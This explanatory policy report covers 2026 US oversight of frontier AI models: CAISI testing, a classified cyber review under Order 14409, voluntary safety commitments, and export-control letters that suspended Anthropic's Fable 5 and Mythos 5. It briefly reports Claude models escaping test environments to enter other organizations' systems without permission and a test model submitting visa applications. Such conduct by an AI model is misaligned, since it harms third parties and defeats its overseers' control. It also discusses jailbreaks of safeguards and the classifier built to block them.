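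The agreements let CAISI test models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do research with the companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced the new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST says developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished chatbot may refuse to write malicious code even if it is able to. Attackers sometimes get around refusals or steal a model's weights, so testers want to measure the underlying ability. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

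By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released. NIST did not say how many took place before release. The announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims but gives no example of one. The figure is good evidence that developers hand over their models, but it doesn't show whether the tests change what they release.

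The office has published some of its results. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing results. If so, outsiders can no longer compare the government's findings with what developers claim about their own models.

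### Section 3 of Order 14409, step by step

The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the new review: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, only has to be consulted. That requirement was a late addition, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a Washington lobbying firm's comparison of the signed order with a draft from May.

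The agencies' first task was to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test such a model if it had an agreement with the developer.

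The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. "Such a determination" may refer only to setting the threshold, because it follows a phrase about doing so. The law firm Skadden, in a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, interprets it as also covering the decision on each model. On that reading, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

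A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. The order doesn't require developers to ask, and it sets no deadline for the answer. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. For companies that release a new model every few months, 90 days could have used up most of the time a model was ahead of its rivals.

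The 30 days are counted back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give partners access on March 31 and the public access on April 30, a full 30-day review would begin on March 1, and the public would wait two months from that date. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage. The government's review could also be much shorter, since 30 days is the maximum.

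Trusted partners are organizations that get early access to a covered model, mainly so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same model. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

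The order promises protection for confidential information and intellectual property during the review, and safeguards against insider leaks, but leaves the details open. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's note, expects careful negotiation over trade secrets, model weights and who receives them. A developer risks much less if officials query a model on the developer's servers than if they hold a copy of the weights.

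Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so an NSA official could not cite the section as authority to make a developer wait for approval. WilmerHale notes that participating developers keep control over when they release a model to the public.

The disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so the Commerce Department could still use its export-control powers against a model, as it did with Anthropic's the same month.

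### The unpublished framework

The order directed agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Some companies evidently learned more about the framework than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely missed the preview, and that in early September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Developers who publish their weights arguably have the greatest need to see the rules in advance. If the NSA decides after release that a model should have been covered, they cannot recall weights that thousands of people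 have downloaded, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access.

On October 13, the White House had still not released the framework, and the public did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question matters particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements. If the framework barred such sharing, the institute could lose access to American models until after release.

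The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but does not require the framework to be secret. The White House could keep the tests and the threshold secret and still publish the procedure, including what developers hand over, how officials protect it, and how a developer can dispute a designation.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document on how developers should control their own models. The press has called it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.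 Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

The document has four main commitments. It gave no dates for them. Stan sets out in full the deadlines that followed on December 3.

| Commitment of September 29 | Deadline agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
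| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by December 31 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by January 31 |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow audit.

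The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The hacking provision followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The auditors and internal teams report to the company's board. As Mascellino describes the terms, none requires a company to send those reports to the government. The Joint Commitment therefore calls for developers to produce more information about their own safety than section 3 of the June order does, but gives officials no right to see it.

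The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also called the document "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers about their products.

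Supporters see the document as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

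The administration soon began to ask for information as well. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman disclosed in October that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and the incident prompted the first action by Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

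The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so companies can't tell from the planned system when a report would count as late or what the consequence would be.

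### Why companies join

The June order does not penalize developers for staying out of the voluntary review, but wanting to keep government contracts is one reason to join, and developers saw from the export-control letter to Anthropic that the government could take harsher measures. Levi and colleagues warn that developers that stay out may also be at a disadvantage when seeking early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as trusted partners.

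OpenAI's decision suggests that the exact terms were not its main concern. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported the company's promise to comply on June 5, three days after Trump signed the order and almost two months before the framework was ready. OpenAI could not have known what it would have to hand over or how officials would choose partners. The promise was also fairly easy to make, because the company already had an agreement with CAISI and could withdraw later without breaking any law.

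Developers benefit from the tests too. National security agencies know about attack methods and weaknesses that companies may not, so their testing can alert a developer to a dangerous capability before it harms someone. Voluntary cooperation may also weaken the case for compulsory rules. Duball describes the September commitments as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains at an impasse. A company that prefers its own controls to a regulator's has a strong incentive to make the stopgap look adequate.

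The June order does not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm a model later causes, even if the developer let the NSA test the model.

### Whether the process should stay confidential

The best argument for a voluntary, confidential process is that developers may share more. Biden's reporting requirement covered only tests that companies had chosen to run. Under the CAISI agreements, government staff run their own tests, often on versions of a model without its usual safeguards. A developer would be less willing to hand over such a version if it expected the results to reach the press or prosecutors.

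A voluntary process is also quicker to set up and change. The Bureau of Industry and Security never finished turning its 2024 survey into a permanent rule, while CAISI signed, renegotiated and extended its agreements without rulemaking. This flexibility is useful because tests that challenged last year's models may be too easy for this year's.

The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is strong. If the tests were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments could learn which cyber operations American agencies consider most dangerous. Developers also need to protect trade secrets, and a stolen copy of an unreleased model without safeguards could do serious damage.

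The secrecy does more harm as the review becomes more important. A developer that has never seen the threshold can't plan for it, and a researcher who suspects that the benchmark measures the wrong skills can't show it. A company that joined voluntarily may also have trouble challenging a designation in court. Large developers whose staff hold security clearances can raise objections privately, but a small company or an open-source project usually can't.

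The need for candor justifies less secrecy than the White House has chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the government after the 2024 test reports came out, which suggests that publishing selected results doesn't necessarily drive developers away. That evidence comes from only two companies, and the models in those reports lacked the hacking abilities of 2026 models. Still, the government could publish the rules of the review process without revealing anything about any company's model.

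The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, has proposed a middle course in Iris Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The proposal's main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These research organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for federal agencies under long-term agreements.

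Liu chose such centers because they already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experts, and because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when FedRAMP approves a cloud service. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. The added time could still be a problem, since the whole review has to fit into 30 days unless the assessor starts during the model's development.

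The centers would be independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which sponsors much of the centers' work, so a center might hesitate to tell the agency that its threshold was wrong. The center's assessments would presumably also be classified, so the public would have to trust two institutions instead of one, and the proposal would do less to reassure outsiders than to catch technical errors.

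Liu also suggests that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. This would be easier to adopt and would help more people. A regional utility or small security company that failed to get early access could use the criteria to judge whether it had grounds to object. NIST could write the criteria without disclosing anything about the benchmark.

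## Export-control letters and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump created a voluntary review for advanced models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either one. Anthropic turned both off for everyone that night, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

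### How export controls can apply inside the United States

Export controls determine which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, to whom, and for what purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveyed AI developers in 2024, also controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most exports need no license. BIS requires one mainly when an item is on its control list and the destination is sensitive, or when the buyer or intended use worries officials. A person who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

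BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a named item or transaction. The company must comply at once. BIS has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public restriction, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. In August 2022, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and in October it issued a general rule on advanced chips.

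A company can also export something without sending it abroad. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are US citizens or hold green cards. It exists because people can take home what they learn without carrying anything customs officers could stop. Someone who uses a chatbot, however, sees its answers and learns little about how to build it.

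### The report to officials and the letter of June 12

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cyber defenders. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials hadn't objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another source who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

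On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1:00 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model (summarized in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026,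 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He ordered Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign person anywhere, access to the models, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply. He cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might get the models, but gave no details of the weakness.

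Americans could still have used both models lawfully. But Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models.

### How access returned

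Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, which he then did in two steps.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | Open to selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person; Anthropic shuts off all users | Same |
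| June 26 | No change | No license needed for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's |
| June 30 | License requirement withdrawn; public access returns the next day | License requirement withdrawn; talks continue on restoring access for more partners |

The June 26 list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to a copy of the letter reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

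The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also repeated Amazon's work with other models, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Government researchers at CAISI tested both Fable 5's new safeguards and the ones in place on June 12, and by Anthropic's account they considered both extraordinarily strong.

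### What Anthropic agreed to do

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He warned that the department could restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

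Anthropic published a longer list of its own, which combined new proposals with work it had already been doing:

- designated agencies get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards too
- the company tells officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them
- it sets up joint research teams and gives the government computing power for tests
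- it works with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard

Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is effectively a reporting requirement for one company. No regulation contains it, and a late report isn't a crime in itself. But Anthropic has seen that a license requirement can take a product away from all its customers in an evening, and it has far more reason to fear that than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. Published accounts of Lutnick's letter don't define malicious activity or give a deadline for reporting it, so officials have a lot of room to decide that Anthropic has broken the promise.

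### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. That provision suits an is-informed letter because Congress listed informing a person of a license requirement as an example of an interim control.

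But section 4817 also requires the government to identify these technologies through a process that involves several agencies and gives the public a chance to comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed that process (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from Representative Sam Liccardo's office). Nothing public suggests that he had. Government lawyers could reply that interim controls exist for threats that can't wait for public comment. That is a reasonable defense of a restriction that lasts a few weeks, but if it also covered long-term restrictions, the department would never need to use the process.

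This appears to be the first time the department has used section 4817 against one company by private letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, but it had controlled other emerging technologies under the section, including some chip design software in August 2022, through published rules that applied to every exporter.

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a license for any item the regulations cover when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials don't have to identify an emerging technology first. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws gives the concern about military intelligence users a factual basis.

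### Whether a model is a controlled technology

Both provisions apply only if the models are items that the export regulations cover. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as a machine or a program. Lutnick didn't identify that other item. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control model weights in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

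Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible before the letter's text became public. Of the three things he says the government might control, the model's weights have the strongest case for being treated as technology, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would restrict only some of the company's foreign employees. For Mythos 5, those employees were among the people Lutnick exempted on June 26, so he lifted the legally strongest part of the ban before much of the rest.

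The model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use a cyberattack tool. An answer clearly reaches the user, so this theory avoids the question of whether the model has left the country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted the two models by name, not particular answers. Requiring a license for the whole model also blocks harmless requests, such as a user in Paris asking for a recipe. To justify such a broad restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

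Classifying the models as software wouldn't solve the problem. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run, and a foreign student in Boston who types a question into Fable 5 receives neither.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software. This argument seems weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but never had a copy of it.

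### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick restricted access to the running model, Rozenshtein's third category, and this was the hardest part of the letter to defend. BIS told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

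In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled items. Critics treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. It is some evidence, but Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt about existing law, and one chamber's views in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

Commerce's best reply would probably be that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers let a rival copy those abilities, access can transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which is difficult but possible. That possibility has not led BIS to treat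 object code as a deemed export. The comparison is fair, although distillation may be more practical. The argument would support limits on very heavy use or a ban on accounts linked to rival laboratories, but not a requirement that a Canadian programmer get a license to ask one question.

### Why the worldwide reach is hard to justify

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet Lutnick required a license for every foreign person. The government can defend this by pointing to the word "diversion". Chinese intelligence officers wouldn't open accounts in their own names, and a chatbot company can't easily tell whether a customer in Germany is acting for someone else, so a ban limited to China and Russia would miss many of the people it was meant to stop.

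That argument works for anonymous customers, but not for the British government's testing institute or for employees Anthropic had already vetted. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to impose a requirement on this basis worldwide and for every use.

If the case had reached judgment, a court would probably have found that remote use of the models wasn't an export, because BIS had taken that position in its own opinions. The government could still have won, because judges usually defer to it on national security and court review of export controls is limited.

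The department could have chosen a more transparent route. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, once it has identified the capabilities that concern it. Every developer would then know which models need a license.

### No interagency review, and no court ruling

BIS sent the letter without a formal review by other departments. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments can examine the application. Kessler said that BIS does not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for an is-informed letter. BIS therefore needed fewer formal steps to restrict Fable 5 than it would have needed to license one foreign customer to use it.

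Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI does that work. The administration hasn't published any assessment from before June 12, by CAISI or anyone else, so outsiders can't tell how much officials had checked in the day between Amazon's report and the letter.

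The only known legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on June 23. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so it would have lost part of its access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also relied on the major questions doctrine.

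Legion dropped the suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), complained that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic never joined the case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts and preparing to go public, and negotiation restored its products much faster than a lawsuit was likely to. No court ruled against the department, so it can send the same kind of letter again.

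### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next developer with a model of similar ability. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

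The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

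OpenAI cooperated, calling the arrangement a short-term step toward a wider release, but said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. On July 8, the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government had held back the wider release for at least twelve days without citing any power to do so.

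### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now controls which standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early, and when the public can have them. It accepts that no single step creates a licensing system, but thinks that together they create de facto licensing, in which developers wait for approval that no law requires.

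Critics with very different politics objected to the government's approach. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, described an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor" one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The free-market R Street Institute asked whether the government could now shut down a model whenever anyone reported a weakness in it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

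The government's security case deserves more weight than some of these critics give it. Anthropic itself had kept earlier Mythos models from the public because of their hacking ability. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept hundreds of millions of users from using those abilities. A major cloud company had told officials that the safeguards could fail. If the problem had been as serious as Sacks described, giving users access to something like a working cyberweapon, waiting a week for a full evaluation might have been reckless. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted in much the same way.

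The case is weaker on the evidence available now. Less capable models could do what Amazon had demonstrated, and the government took no action against them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. An is-informed letter also can't reach a Chinese developer. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic a month earlier, warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

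Officials also deny that they license anything. A White House official told CNBC that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Officials can cite the June order, which disclaims mandatory licensing, but that disclaimer gives developers little protection because Lutnick could act under export law without violating it.

Officials' statements about their own policy are better evidence than the disclaimer. The day after the letter, one told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that don't follow the route in the June order, and that the industry has now learned this. Officials have therefore told developers to seek approval and warned them what may happen if they don't.

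The critics' description is therefore accurate for models of that ability in June and July 2026. It doesn't fit the rest of the market, because the same official said other models fell below the threshold. The effect on OpenAI is less certain than the Center for American Progress suggests. OpenAI was already working with the government before Anthropic received its letter, so it might have accepted some limits anyway. The letter probably had more influence on OpenAI's acceptance of limits it considered too strict.

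A developer could be worse off under this arrangement than under a licensing law, which would normally set criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Many critics want Congress to provide those protections rather than end the government's power to intervene. Anthropic has said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency that would check an urgent report within 72 hours and match the remedy to the danger. A narrow weakness might require only a patch and monitoring, while a severe one could justify a temporary ban. Export law gave Lutnick few such intermediate options.

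### Later models

In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration planned to decide which organizations could use future frontier models before their wider release. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in such rollouts. Another said the White House would make these decisions through "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The White House official's denial was a response to this story. CNBC named only Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6 as restricted.

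Outsiders would have trouble spotting any later delay. Is-informed letters are private, the White House has kept its review framework secret, and a developer that agrees to wait two weeks doesn't have to announce it. But companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic still warned in its fall prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company also told investors its position on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

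## Enforcement through regulators, grants and lawsuits

A president can also act through officials who already have the power to regulate, hand out money or sue. In Order 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions to challenge or displace state AI laws, including some that make developers report on safety. The order itself requires nothing of developers. It could reduce what they have to report, although one of the tasks it assigns could also lead to a new federal reporting requirement.

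### Why the order cannot override state law

The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not list executive orders. A federal agency's regulation can override, or preempt, a state law only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue the regulation.

The Supreme Court applied this limit to a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican prisoners on death row, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had not made the ruling binding in American courts and Bush could not do so by memorandum. Trump's order has a weaker basis than Bush's memorandum because it rests on a policy Trump announced himself rather than on a treaty commitment.

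In the order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that his administration must work with Congress on a national standard and should meanwhile "check the most onerous and excessive laws". He did not claim that the order overrides state laws. A state AI law stays in force until the state repeals it, a court blocks it or valid federal law displaces it. A developer that stops complying with a state law because of the order can still face a state penalty.

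In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have tied some federal broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation. Under Justice Jackson's framework, that vote weakens the legal position of a president who tries to get a similar result without Congress.

### The argument for a single national standard

The administration's best argument is that a developer sells the same model in every state. The developer can change a notice for users in Colorado, but training a separate model for them would be impractical. A strict rule about how models behave in one large state can therefore become the rule everywhere, even though people in the other 49 states had no vote on it. Trump also argued that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers, and that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models.

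The start-up argument is weak against state laws that cover only the largest frontier developers. Many other state laws regulate a particular use of AI, such as screening job applicants, and a company can adjust that use without retraining the model. Blocking state laws before Congress passes a national standard also leaves no standard in place.

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development. Trump's order also directed his advisers to propose legislation that would not override lawful state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on states' own use of AI. The administration issued a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, according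 to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

It is reasonable to argue for a national standard in Congress, but that argument is not grounds for a judge to strike down a state law today.

### What the order required and when

Besides the legislative proposal, the order set five main tasks. Agencies had finished only the first on time.

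| Task | Power cited in the order | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | None beyond the attorney general's usual power to litigate | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on advising about communications policy | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
| Conditions on broadband grants | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) | March 11, 2026 | Not announced by April 24 |
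| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a reporting standard | None | 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws | Deadline not yet running on April 24 |
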